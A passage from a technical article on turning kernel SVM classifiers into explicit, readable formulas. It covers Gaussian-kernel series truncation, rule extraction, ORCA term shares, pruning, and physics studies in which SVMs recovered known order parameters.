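Each power of x·z multiplies out into monomials, as it does in the polynomial kernel. The SVM becomes

f(x) = exp(−γ|x|²) P(x) + b

where P is a polynomial with infinitely many terms. A monomial x₁^k₁ ⋯ xₙ^kₙ of degree m has the coefficient

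[(2γ)ᵐ / (k₁! ⋯ kₙ!)] · Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ|xᵢ|²) xᵢ₁^k₁ ⋯ xᵢₙ^kₙ

Take one input variable, a training point at 1 in class +1 and another at −1 in class −1. With γ = ½ and C large enough, both dual coefficients are about 1.157 and b is 0:

f(x) = 1.403 exp(−x²/2) (x + x³/6 + x⁵/120 + …)

The factor in front is always positive, so when b is zero it doesn't affect the sign of f, and the class here is the sign of x. The factor does matter for other values of b. If a user lowers b to −0.5 to get fewer false alarms, the SVM predicts class +1 only between about 0.37 and 2.29, because at larger x the Gaussian factor makes the first part smaller than 0.5. Without the factor, the SVM would predict +1 for every x above 0.35. Multiplying f by exp(x²/2) would remove the factor from P and keep the sign, but it would turn the bias into −0.5 exp(x²/2), which expands into another infinite series.

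No rearrangement can turn f into a polynomial unless f is constant, and a constant f is useless as a classifier. Far from all the support vectors, every kernel term tends to 0, so f tends to b, and a polynomial that levels off in every direction is constant. Restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't help. Because f has a convergent power series around every point, if it matched a polynomial on any open region, it would match that polynomial everywhere.

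For the same reason, the kernel part cannot absorb the bias. Mathematicians already knew that the function space of the Gaussian kernel contains no non-zero polynomial, not even a constant. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem* (Dette and Zhigljavsky, 2021) extends this result to a much larger class of smooth kernels that depend only on x − z.

### Cutting the series short

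Stopping the series at a finite degree gives an approximation, and the degree needed depends on the size of t = 2γ x·z. When t = 1, the terms up to degree 4 add up to 2.708, within 0.4% of the true value, 2.718. When t = 10, the terms don't start to shrink until after degree 10, and getting the error below 1% requires degree 18.

| t = 2γ x·z | Degree needed for 1% error | Monomials with 10 variables |
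|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 6 | 8,008 |
| 5 | 11 | 352,716 |
| 10 | 18 | 13,123,110 |

Only wide kernels therefore have fairly short approximations. With n standardised variables, a typical input has a squared length of about n, and scikit-learn's default γ is 1/n, so t is about 2 for two typical inputs that point in the same direction. Making γ five times larger raises t to about 10.

The choice of origin also matters, even though the kernel depends only on the distance between points. If two patients both have a temperature of 38 degrees and γ = ½, the kernel value is 1, but t is 38² = 1,444, so the series needs a degree above 1,500. Subtracting 37 from every temperature leaves the kernel unchanged and reduces t to 1, for which degree 4 is enough. It is therefore best to centre the data before truncating the series.

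A 1% error in the kernel can cause a much larger error in f, because the errors from the support vectors add up, each weighted by its dual coefficient. If the dual coefficients sum to 200, kernel errors of up to 0.01 can change f by up to 2, even though f has magnitude 1 at the edge of the margin. Errors from the two classes usually cancel in part, but this isn't guaranteed. Near the boundary, even a tiny error can reverse the predicted class, for example by changing f from 0.02 to −0.01. Comparing predicted classes on new data, especially where f is close to zero, is therefore a better test of a truncated formula than measuring the average error in f.

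In *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel*, Cotter, Keshet and Srebro (2011) tested truncation by training SVMs directly on the terms up to a chosen degree. They kept the factor exp(−γ|x|²), so the rules were not pure polynomials. The table gives test errors for the full Gaussian kernel, the truncated version and an ordinary polynomial kernel of the same degree.

| Data | Degree | Gaussian | Truncated | Polynomial |
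|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4 | 14.9% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digit 8) | 2 | 0.42% | 0.54% | 0.58% |
| TIMIT (the speech sound /k/) | 3 | 10.8% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| Forest cover | 4 | 3.3% | 12.3% | 13.6% |

Truncation came close on the first three data sets but failed on the fourth, the forest data. The best Gaussian kernel for that set was very narrow (γ = 16), and copying the class of the nearest training point also worked almost optimally. A low-degree polynomial can't fit such local detail. Cotter and colleagues chose the settings by test error, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic but can't explain a gap of nine percentage points.

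The last column is the most useful for someone who wants a readable rule. The ordinary polynomial kernel did nearly as well as the truncated Gaussian on the first three data sets, and its expansion is exact. So if a low-degree truncation is good enough, it makes more sense to train a polynomial kernel than to train a Gaussian one and then truncate it.

*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows that regression with a Gaussian kernel tends to polynomial regression as the kernel becomes infinitely wide, which suggests why wide Gaussian kernels behave like polynomials. In some cases the limit is a good approximation even when the kernel is far from flat. The result covers regression and doesn't by itself prove the same for SVMs.

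### Binary inputs are an exception

If every input is −1 or +1, any function of the inputs is a finite polynomial. Since xⱼ² = 1, higher powers disappear and only products of different variables remain. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ such products, including the constant. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) therefore treats functions of binary inputs as polynomials of degree at most n.

This applies even to the Gaussian kernel. Two binary inputs contribute 0 to the squared distance where they agree and 4 where they differ, so

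exp(−γ|x − z|²) = Πⱼ [(1 + q)/2 + xⱼzⱼ(1 − q)/2], where q = exp(−4γ)

Each bracket is 1 when xⱼ and zⱼ agree and q when they differ. The right-hand side is a weighted all-subsets kernel, so a Gaussian SVM on yes-or-no questions has an exact polynomial rule, with up to 1,048,576 terms for 20 questions. The formula holds only for inputs of exactly −1 or +1, so it doesn't apply to an answer halfway between yes and no.

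### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, approximate the Gaussian kernel with a finite formula of another kind. Each feature is cos(ω·x + θ), where ω is a list of random weights from a normal distribution and θ is a random angle. Narrower kernels need a wider spread of weights. A linear SVM trained on D such features gives

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ cos(ωⱼ·x + θⱼ) + b

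This formula is explicit and exact for that trained linear SVM, but it only approximates the SVM that the full Gaussian kernel would have given. It is also nearly unreadable, because each cosine usually mixes all the variables in random proportions, so a weight wⱼ doesn't describe any particular variable or interaction. Rerunning the method with new random numbers gives different terms, even if the predictions hardly change.

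Cotter and colleagues found that the truncated series needs many more features than random cosines to reach the same accuracy, although monomials often take less computation when most inputs are zero. *Local Random Feature Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (2022) replaces the monomials in the truncated series with a smaller number of random features, which saves computation but loses the readable terms.

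### Strings and graphs

Some kernels compare objects that aren't lists of numbers. A simple string kernel for DNA counts how often each three-letter sequence occurs in two strands, multiplies the two counts for each sequence and adds up the products. There are 4³ = 64 such sequences, so the kernel meets the finiteness criterion and the classifier is a weighted sum of 64 counts. The classifier is not a polynomial in the original inputs, because a letter such as G has no numerical value. The same applies to kernels that compare molecules by counting shared fragments of their graphs. Some graph kernels compare paths of unlimited length, so their list of counts is infinite.

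### If-then rules extracted from SVMs

Researchers have also tried to explain SVMs with if-then rules, such as "if age > 65 and weight > 50, then class +1". Such a rule usually gives only a class for one region, whereas an algebraic rule gives the value of f at every input. A set of if-then rules normally approximates the SVM's predictions.

In the circle example, the exact rule assigns class −1 when x₁² + x₂² is below 2.5. The largest square inside that circle with sides parallel to the axes gives the rule "if x₁ and x₂ are both between −1.12 and 1.12, then class −1". This square covers only 64% of the circle's area. More rectangles would cover more of the circle, but no finite number would match its curved boundary exactly.

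One of the earliest methods, SVM+Prototypes, dates from the early 2000s. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes how it separates the classes with an SVM, clusters the points on each side and finds a typical point, or prototype, for each cluster. It then uses the prototypes and support vectors to define regions. When the regions are ellipsoids, each condition is a quadratic inequality in the inputs, of the form that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes. Such a rule looks like an expanded quadratic kernel, but its coefficients come from the shape of a cluster and not from the SVM's decision function.

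Because extracted rules are approximate, researchers measure their fidelity, the share of tested cases in which a rule and the model agree. High fidelity doesn't guarantee agreement on other cases. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes an algorithm that builds a rule one condition at a time, choosing each condition by its effect on fidelity. The paper also warns that doctors and patients may not fully understand the resulting rules, despite their logical form.

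*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 methods for extracting rules and similar descriptions from trained models. Nearly half are "pedagogical": they use only the model's predictions, so they work with any classifier. The "decompositional" methods use the internals of a particular type of model, such as an SVM's support vectors. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the methods, and only 10 of those were available as reusable libraries.

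Newer work often starts from models that already contain rules. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares methods for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each path through a tree is an if-then rule. New methods specifically for SVMs seem to be rare. For a Gaussian SVM, the most practical way to get if-then rules today is probably a pedagogical method, with a separate fidelity check near the boundary, where most of the disagreements can occur even when the overall score is high.

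## When is the exact formula short enough to read?

An exact polynomial can have three terms or sixteen billion. For the usual polynomial kernel, the length depends on the number of input variables n and the degree d. A monomial of degree at most d shares out d powers among the n variables and one extra slot for unused powers. Counting the constant as a monomial, the number of ways to do this is

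(n + d choose d) = (n + d)(n + d − 1) ⋯ (n + 1) / d!

| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 30 | 496 | 5,456 | 46,376 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 308,505 | 80,931,145 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

A patient reader can work through 66 terms on one page. At 50 terms to a page, the cubic formula for 100 inputs fills more than 3,500 pages.

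### Why training leaves almost every term in

Training with an SVM's penalty rarely sets coefficients to zero, so it removes few of the terms counted above. The penalty is half the squared length of the weight vector, so a weight c adds ½c² to it. Suppose that moving one weight from zero to a small value c reduces the training loss by gc. The net change is ½c² − gc, which is lowest at c = g. The weight is therefore zero only if g is exactly zero, and a term that helps very little stays in the formula with a very small weight.

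An L1 penalty adds λ|c| to the objective instead, where λ sets its strength. The net change is then λ|c| − gc, which is smallest at c = 0 whenever |g| is below λ. L1 penalties can therefore remove terms that squared penalties would only shrink.

With a squared penalty, most of the zero weights belong to monomials that are zero at every training point. Chang and colleagues counted the non-zero weights in their quadratic classifiers. The ijcnn1 data set has 22 inputs, which give 276 possible monomials. Of these, 45 are always zero because they multiply inputs that are never both non-zero, and the other 231 all received non-zero weights. On news20, a collection of documents with over a million word features, 3.1 billion of 918 billion possible weights were non-zero.

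### Grouping the terms with ORCA

If a formula is too long to read term by term, a reader can still ask which kinds of terms dominate it. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues developed Orthogonal Representation Contribution Analysis (ORCA) to answer this question for SVMs with a particular family of kernels.

The construction starts with one variable, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, of rising degree. The polynomials are orthonormal, meaning that under a chosen weighting of the interval, the average of pⱼpₖ is 0 for two different polynomials and 1 for a polynomial multiplied by itself. With uniform weighting these are the Legendre polynomials:

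p₀ = 1, p₁ = √3 x, p₂ = (√5/2)(3x² − 1), …

The one-variable kernel is the sum of pₖ(x)pₖ(z) for k from 0 to a highest power h. The full kernel multiplies the one-variable kernels together, so it expands into (h + 1)ⁿ terms, each the product of one polynomial per variable. The coefficient of a term is

c = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ p_k₁(xᵢ₁) p_k₂(xᵢ₂) ⋯ p_kₙ(xᵢₙ)

This is a sum over support vectors, as for the polynomial kernel, but without the counting fractions. The squared coefficients add up to the squared norm that training penalises. This total also equals the average of (f − b)² over the input range, under the chosen weighting. ORCA divides each squared coefficient by the total to get that term's share.

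Orthogonality keeps single-variable effects out of the interaction terms. With uniform weighting, x₁² averages ⅓, so the ordinary monomial x₁²x₂ contains ⅓x₂, an effect of x₂ alone. In its Legendre expansion, this single-variable part accounts for 56% of the monomial's squared norm and the interaction for 44%.

ORCA then adds up the shares separately by total degree, by interaction order (the number of variables in a term) and by variable. Each variable gets a marginal share, from terms that contain only that variable, and a global share, from all terms that contain it. In the XOR rule −x₁x₂, both variables have a marginal share of 0 and a global share of 1, because the only term contains both.

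After training and model selection, the analyst computes the coefficients and checks that the shares add up to 1. The analyst then draws a map with total degree on one axis and interaction order on the other, coloured by share. A second chart shows the marginal and global shares of each variable and the share of each pair. The charts summarise the classifier in a few dozen numbers without changing it or shortening its formula.

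### Four problems with matched scores

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues first tried ORCA on four artificial problems with two inputs. They labelled each problem's 1,200 training points by whether a known expression was above or below its median. All four SVMs used the Legendre kernel with powers up to 2 (nine terms) and C = 1. The table gives the shares of the squared norm.

| Expression behind the training labels | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Single variables | Pairs |
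|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁(x₁) + 0.8p₁(x₂) | 0.814 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 0.814 | 0.186 |
| p₂(x₁) + 0.8p₁(x₂) | 0.389 | 0.607 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.005 |
| 0.8[p₁(x₁) + p₁(x₂) + p₁(x₁)p₁(x₂)] | 0.577 | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| p₁(x₁)p₁(x₂) | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The second and fourth classifiers both have most of their norm at degree 2, but one uses almost no interactions and the other uses almost only interactions, so we can't tell them apart by degree alone.

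All four classifiers scored 0.900 on their test sets because the researchers constructed the test labels to produce that score. For each trained SVM, they chose 500 test points on each side of its boundary, ranked them by decision value and assigned labels in a fixed pattern that made exactly 100 of the 1,000 predictions wrong. The test labels did not depend on the expressions behind the training labels. The exercise therefore provides no evidence of how often equally accurate classifiers differ in structure on real data.

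In the first row, the labels came from an additive linear expression, yet the SVM put 0.186 of its squared norm on interactions, nearly all of it at degree 3. One probable reason is that the norm is an average of squared values, so training favours a function that is steep near the boundary and flatter further away. Giving a linear function this shape takes cubic terms. The kernel allows powers only up to 2 in each variable, which rules out x₁³, so every cubic term has to be an interaction, such as x₁²x₂. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues note that ORCA describes the trained SVM, which may differ in structure from the rule that generated the labels.

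### One data set, five kernels

Their second experiment is a fairer comparison because the data stay fixed. It uses 300 points on two interleaved spirals, one per class, with 200 for training and 100 for testing. The boundary was nearly straight when the highest power was 1 and clearly followed the spirals when it was 8. Raising it to 12 or more mostly added small wiggles, so the researchers chose 8, which gives 81 terms. They then trained five SVMs whose kernels differed only in how they weighted the interval from −1 to 1.

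| Kernel | Test accuracy | Share of pairs | Share at odd degrees | Degree needed for 95% of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre (uniform) | 0.97 | 0.804 | 0.991 | 15 |
| Chebyshev (more weight at the ends) | 0.97 | 0.872 | 0.988 | 15 |
| Gegenbauer (more weight in the middle) | 0.99 | 0.702 | 0.993 | 13 |
| Asymmetric Jacobi | 0.97 | 0.835 | 0.612 | 13 |
| The same, reversed | 0.97 | 0.831 | 0.606 | 14 |

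All five classifiers rely mainly on pairs, as expected when the class depends on both distance and angle. The values in the odd-degree column vary much more with the kernel. Rotating the double spiral by 180 degrees swaps the two classes, so f should roughly change sign when both inputs do. In the three symmetric kernels, the odd-degree terms change sign in exactly this way. The asymmetric kernels don't separate odd and even functions by degree. In one of them, p₁ is proportional to 1 + 3x, so even the function x needs a constant term, which has degree 0, to cancel the 1. A share at even degrees can therefore come from the choice of polynomials rather than the shape of the boundary.

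None of these formulas is readable, even with only two inputs. Cutting the Gegenbauer formula at degree 13 keeps at least 95% of the squared norm but removes only 6 of the 81 terms. A spiral needs high powers however the terms are grouped.

### Six measurements of the spine

Soto-Larrosa and colleagues used a real dataset, Vertebral Column, which contains six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine for 310 patients. 100 patients are normal, and 210 have a slipped disc or spondylolisthesis, in which a vertebra slides out of position. The researchers compared 5,070 settings by cross-validation on 207 patients. In the selected SVM, each variable can have a power of up to 2, so the formula has 3⁶ = 729 terms. Its accuracy on the other 103 patients was 0.835, compared with 0.680 for always predicting the larger class.

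| Variables in the term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |
| Share of the squared norm | 6.2% | 13.4% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 5.6% |

Terms with three or more variables hold 80% of the squared norm, but this is weak evidence that the diagnosis depends on complicated interactions, because such terms also make up 90% of the formula. The average single-variable term holds about five times as much of the squared norm as the average four-variable term. The kernel penalises a coefficient equally whether its term has one variable or six, so training doesn't favour simple terms. The search also included no linear or ordinary quadratic kernel, so the result doesn't show that the complicated terms were needed.

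The variable with the largest global share, 0.90, is the grade of spondylolisthesis. This is reassuring but expected, since 150 of the 210 abnormal patients have that condition. The shares of pelvic incidence, pelvic tilt and sacral slope are harder to interpret. Geometrically, pelvic incidence is the sum of the other two, so replacing it with that sum gives a different polynomial with the same value for every patient. The shares describe only the polynomial that training found. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues leave for future work whether the shares are stable across training samples.

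### Drawing an SVM with one and two variables at a time

Van Belle and colleagues asked when an SVM can be drawn as a sum of contributions that each depend on one or two variables. Their chart adapts the nomogram, a points chart that doctors already use with simpler statistical models. It shows single variables as colour bars and pairs as squares, and leaves out all terms with three or more variables, which together form a rest term.

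For the Gaussian kernel, the size of the rest term depends on the width. Take three inputs and write uⱼ = exp(−γ(xⱼ − zⱼ)²) − 1. The kernel is then

K = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂)(1 + u₃)

K = 1 + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + (u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

and the last product is the rest. Suppose that two points differ by 1 in each input. With a narrow kernel, γ = 2, each uⱼ is −0.865 and the rest is −0.647. The true kernel value is 0.002, but leaving out the rest gives 0.649. With a wide kernel, γ = 1/128, each uⱼ is −0.008 and the rest is smaller than a millionth. The one- and two-variable parts are then almost the whole kernel.

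The experiments mostly follow this pattern. The table shows how often the SVM and the drawable part of its formula predicted the same class. Where the paper reports training and test results separately, the table gives the training results. The first three data sets are artificial. The circles and the checkerboard each have three inputs, one of them irrelevant.

| Data | Kernel | Same class |
|---|---|---|
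| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 2 | 41% |
| Two circles | Gaussian, γ = 1/128 | 100% |
| Two circles | Polynomial, degree 2 | 100% (exact) |
| Checkerboard | Gaussian, γ = 1/16 | 56% |
| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 99% |
| Two overlapping classes | Gaussian, γ = 1/64 | 100% |
| Iris (flowers) | Gaussian, γ = 1/32 | 98% |
| Pima (diabetes) | Gaussian, γ = 1/128 | 100% |
| German credit, 3 inputs | Polynomial, degree 3 | 99% |

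In the circles problem, all three SVMs classified every test point correctly, so the unreadable formula was no more accurate than the others. Van Belle and colleagues suggest choosing the lowest degree or the widest kernel among the settings that do about equally well in cross-validation. This advice is easy to follow and probably the best in the paper, but it doesn't always help. On a "Swiss roll" problem, in which the classes form a tight spiral, they found no wide kernel that fitted well.

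The Gaussian kernel's failure on the checkerboard is odd, because the kernel is fairly wide at γ = 1/16. The paper reports C = 100,000 for this classifier, which would allow very large dual coefficients that magnify even a small rest term. But that value is outside the search range the paper describes for C, so it may be a misprint.

Even when a chart is accurate, someone who reads only a variable's own colour bar can get the direction of its effect wrong. In the German credit example, the bar for loan duration shows that a longer loan lowers an applicant's score. For one applicant, extending the loan from 35 to 50 months reduced duration's own contribution by 0.84 points. But the contributions from its interactions with the account balance and the loan amount rose by 0.73 and 0.89, so the total score rose by 0.78. The number of interaction squares, one for each pair of inputs, also grows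 quickly, from 15 for 6 inputs to 435 for 30.

### Dropping terms and measuring the damage

A reader who wants a shorter formula has to give up exactness, and should then measure how far the short formula g departs from the original f. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ − 0.1x₁²

Dropping the last two terms leaves g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. The dropped terms add up to at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in size, so the predicted class can't change where |f| is above 0.4. This guarantee requires no data, and it covers about 80% of inputs if they are spread evenly over the square. In fact, the signs of f and g differ on only about 1% of the square.

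Dropping thousands of small terms makes the guarantee useless, because their sizes add up. The direct comparison still works, but it should use new data, as with a truncated Gaussian series. Reporting the disagreement separately for inputs inside the margin, where |f| is below 1, is also useful.

Because ORCA's terms are orthonormal, dropping terms that together make up a share s of the squared norm causes a typical (root-mean-square) error of √s times the typical size of f − b, under the kernel's weighting. A formula that keeps 95% of the squared norm therefore has a typical error of 22% of that size. For the spine classifier, keeping only the one- and two-variable terms would give a typical error of 90%.

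Coefficient size alone doesn't reliably show which terms can be dropped. In the circle example, f = (2/3)(x₁² + x₂²) − 5/3, the two squared terms have equal coefficients. Dropping x₂² changes the predicted class of two of the eight training points, (0, 2) and (0, −2), and adjusting the remaining coefficients cannot separate the classes.

Kudo and Matsumoto (2003), in *Fast Methods for Kernel-Based Text Analysis*, pruned much larger formulas. They expanded SVMs for Japanese text, which used yes-or-no features and cubic kernels, and replaced weights close to zero with zero. One of these SVMs was for a parser and had 28,157 features, which can form about 3.7 trillion combinations of three, so they adapted a data-mining algorithm to find the large weights without listing every combination. After pruning, the parser's formula still had 8.26 million terms, and the formula for a program that splits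 text into words had 2.32 million.

Kudo and Matsumoto then removed terms that occurred in very few support vectors. The parser kept about a third of its terms, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 89.29% to 89.34%. They suggest that some rare terms with large weights came from errors or unusual cases in the training data. The word splitter kept half its terms, and its accuracy fell from 97.94% to 97.83%. Pruning helps with speed, but the pruned parser still had over two million terms, too many for a person to read.

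It is also hard to tell from those accuracies how often the classifiers disagree. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The parser's error rate is 10.71% before pruning and 10.66% after, so the two versions may disagree on anywhere from 0.05% to about 21% of cases. Only comparing their outputs directly can narrow that range.

### Fitting a shorter formula

Training with an L1 penalty produces a short formula without pruning, but the result is a new classifier. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on handwritten 3s and 8s, the classifier trained with a squared penalty made 14 errors on 1,984 test images, and the one trained with an L1 penalty made 10. The two therefore disagree on at least 4 images and at most 24, or 1.2% of the test set. The upper bound is this low only because both classifiers are so accurate.

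To stay close to an existing SVM, an analyst can fit the L1-penalised polynomial to the SVM's decision values f(x) instead of the class labels. The fit can use any number of inputs, including unlabelled ones, because the SVM supplies the target values. The analyst needs a separate set of inputs to measure how much the polynomial disagrees with the SVM.

A stricter approach limits the number of terms directly. *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) approximates kernel principal components, the directions in feature space along which the data vary most, by polynomials with at most r terms. To choose the terms, the method creates a "knockoff" of each candidate, an artificial copy that is related to the other candidates in the same way but has no link of its own to the target. It keeps a term only if the term predicts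 the target better than its knockoff by a margin set to limit the expected share of false selections.

Kernel principal components and SVM decision functions are both weighted sums of kernels at training points, so the same kind of fit should work for a classifier. The statistical guarantee applies less readily because it is derived for target values that are true values plus random noise, whereas a trained SVM's decision values have no noise.

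Zhang and Xiong also derive a bound on the approximation error. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of samples grows. The other part is the error of the best possible polynomial with r terms, which more data can't reduce. For classifiers like the double-spiral SVMs, that second part would probably stay large for any polynomial short enough to read.

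## Do extracted formulas recover rules that are already known?

Researchers can test whether training recovers the true rule only on data whose rule they already know. They don't need to know the rule to count the terms in a classifier's formula or check that the formula is exact. Physics has many cases where the rule is known. Physicists divide matter into phases, such as magnetic and non-magnetic iron, and often know an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. They can simulate both phases, train a classifier to tell them apart and compare its formula with the order parameter.

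### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Each site of a grid holds a spin σ of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. The magnetisation per spin, m, is the average of all N spins. On a large square grid at low temperature, most spins agree, so m is close to +1 or −1, with equal probability. Above a critical temperature of about 2.269 (in the model's units), heat randomises the spins and m is close to 0. Because the magnetic phase includes both extremes of m, a single threshold on m² separates the phases but one on m does not.

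Ponte and Melko (2017), in *Kernel methods for interpretable machine learning of order parameters*, trained SVMs on simulated grids at temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9, each labelled with its phase. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) credits them with proposing this use of SVMs. A linear kernel failed, and its coefficients had no visible structure. The quadratic kernel (σ·σ′)² did well after a few dozen training samples and reached about 97% accuracy on a 40 × 40 grid.

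The squared magnetisation is m² = (1/N²) Σ σₐσ_b, summed over all pairs of sites. A 30 × 30 grid has 404,550 different pairs, so the formula has far too many terms to read, but every pair has the same coefficient.

Ponte and Melko expanded the trained SVM and averaged the coefficients of all pairs of spins with the same separation. With C = 10⁻⁶, the averages were almost the same at every separation, so the rule was essentially m². With C = 10⁶, nearby pairs had larger coefficients than distant ones. The resulting rule sums the squared magnetisation of the neighbourhood around each spin. The two classifiers were about equally accurate, so it was impossible to tell from their scores that only one of them was the textbook rule.

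A small C probably has this effect because more dual coefficients reach their upper limit as C shrinks, and the matrix B approaches the plain difference between the averages of σₐσ_b in the two phases. In the magnetic phase, distant spins agree almost as often as close ones. In the other phase, only close spins tend to agree. The difference is therefore roughly equal at all distances, as in m². With a large C, training relies on the configurations that are hardest to classify, which are mostly near the critical temperature and don't represent either phase well.

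Averaging over positions also helped. Each plotted coefficient is a mean over 900 starting sites, which removes much of the noise. This averaging is valid because the model treats all sites alike, but it isn't possible with medical data.

### Bands and products of four spins

In the conserved-magnetisation model, exactly half the spins are +1, so m is always zero and m² is useless. At low temperature, the grid splits into a band of +1 spins and a band of −1 spins, which run either horizontally or vertically. Wang had already devised an order parameter for this model:

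S = (1/L⁴) Σ σₐσ_b [cos(2π(a₁ − b₁)/L) + cos(2π(a₂ − b₂)/L)]

Here L is the side length of the grid and (a₁, a₂) is the position of spin a. Each cosine is 1 for two spins in line with each other and −1 for two spins half a grid apart. S is therefore large when nearby spins agree and spins half a grid apart disagree, as they do when the spins form two bands.

A linear kernel failed again, but with a quadratic kernel and C = 0.0089, Ponte and Melko found that the averaged coefficients closely followed Wang's cosines. They first rescaled the coefficients to the same mean and spread, so the comparison tests only the shape of the formula. The SVM's decision function also agreed well with S when they labelled the data using a wrong critical temperature, 1.85 or 2.05.

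The value of C again mattered even where it barely affected accuracy, which jumped to about 90% near C = 0.001 and then levelled off. The formula kept changing, and at C = 1,000 it no longer matched Wang's. Ponte and Melko conclude that the physical order parameter is found at the smallest C that still gives nearly the best accuracy. This is a sensible default, but they already knew the right answers when they reached it.

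Their hardest test uses the Ising gauge theory, which has no order parameter of the usual kind. The spins sit on the edges of a grid, and in the lowest-energy states the four spins around every small square multiply to +1. The task is to tell these states from random ones. On a 5 × 5 grid, kernels of degree 1 to 3 scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while a kernel of degree 4 approached 100% with enough data.

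No polynomial of degree below 4 could have separated the two classes. Flipping the four spins that meet at any grid point leaves every square's product unchanged, so it turns one lowest-energy state into another. For any product of one, two or three different spins, at least one of these flips reverses its sign. Each such product therefore averages zero over the lowest-energy states, just as it does over random states. Any polynomial of degree 3 or lower therefore has the same average in both classes, so it can't be positive throughout one and negative throughout the other.

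The degree-4 formula had 600 large coefficients, and the rest were close to zero. A grid of this size has 25 squares, and the product of the four spins on each square appears in 4! = 24 orders, which accounts for all 600. Training had picked out 25 products from 230,300 possible ones. This is the most convincing of the three results, because the kernel contained no information about which spins were neighbours. The SVM in this test used C = 10⁶, so a small C isn't always necessary. However, larger grids needed many more training samples, and Ponte and Melko found training slow beyond about 100,000 samples.

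### The tensorial kernel

In many magnets, a spin can point in any direction, so it is written as a unit vector, S = (Sₓ, S_y, S_z). Some phases have hidden order, such as quadrupolar order, in which the spins lie along a common axis but point either way, and the magnetisation is zero. An ordinary quadratic kernel misses this order because its terms multiply only two spin components, and the square of the quadrupolar order parameter contains products of four.

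Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2019), in *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, designed a kernel for such cases. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the lattice into identical clusters of a few spins.
2. In each cluster, form every product of n spin components. The number n is the rank.
3. Average each product over all clusters. These averages are the features φ.
4. Train an SVM with the kernel (φ·φ′)².

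The expansion is the same as for the quadratic kernel, with φ in place of x. The decision function is f = φᵀBφ + b, and the entries of the matrix B are the coefficients to interpret.

### From the matrix to the order parameter

Liu, Greitemann and Pollet (2019), in *Learning multiple order parameters with interpretable machines*, work through the quadrupolar case with one spin per cluster and rank 2. Write Mₐ_b for the lattice average of SₐS_b, where a and b each stand for x, y or z. This gives nine features, so B has 81 entries. After training on 28,000 samples and rescaling, they follow a simple pattern:

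| Pair of features | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Mₓₓ with itself | 1 |
| Mₓₓ with M_yy | −½ |
| Mₓ_y with itself | ¾ |
| Mₓ_y with M_yₓ | ¾ |
| Mₓₓ with Mₓ_y | 0 |

The other axes follow the same pattern, and all remaining entries are zero up to noise. Three weights, ¾, ¾ and −½, reproduce the whole matrix:

f = ¾ Σ Mₐ_b² + ¾ Σ Mₐ_b M_bₐ − ½ (Mₓₓ + M_yy + M_zz)² + b

The first two sums are equal because SₐS_b = S_bSₐ. The last bracket is always 1 because every spin has length 1, so its weight affects only the constant. This leaves

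f = (3/2) Σ Mₐ_b² − ½ + b

f = (3/2) Σ Qₐ_b² + b

where Q is M with ⅓ subtracted from each of Mₓₓ, M_yy and M_zz. Q is the nematic tensor, the order parameter that physicists already used for this phase. If all spins lie along the z axis, M_zz is 1 and the other features are 0, so (3/2) Σ Qₐ_b² is 1 whichever way each spin points. If the directions are random, Mₓₓ, M_yy and M_zz are all ⅓ and the sum is 0.

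Liu and colleagues also varied the training data. The table shows how far the matrix was from the theoretical one under weak and strong regularisation, as a fraction of the theoretical matrix's size. The true critical temperature is 0.52. The constant b should be about −1 if training has found a real transition, because all the disordered samples then lie on the edge of the margin, where f = −1.

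| Training samples | b (weak) | Error (weak) | Error (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures, split at 0.52 | −1.01 | 0.14 | 0.063 |
| All temperatures, split at 0.40 | −6.83 | 1.97 | 0.042 |
| All temperatures, split at 0.64 | −2.32 | 0.14 | 0.087 |
| Two temperatures, one deep in each phase | −1.00 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Two temperatures, both in the ordered phase | −33.9 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
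| Two temperatures, both in the disordered phase | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0.41 |

Samples from deep inside each phase gave the best formula for a real transition, about a hundred times closer than the formula from correctly labeled samples at all temperatures. An analyst who only wanted accurate predictions near the transition would probably have chosen samples close to it instead.

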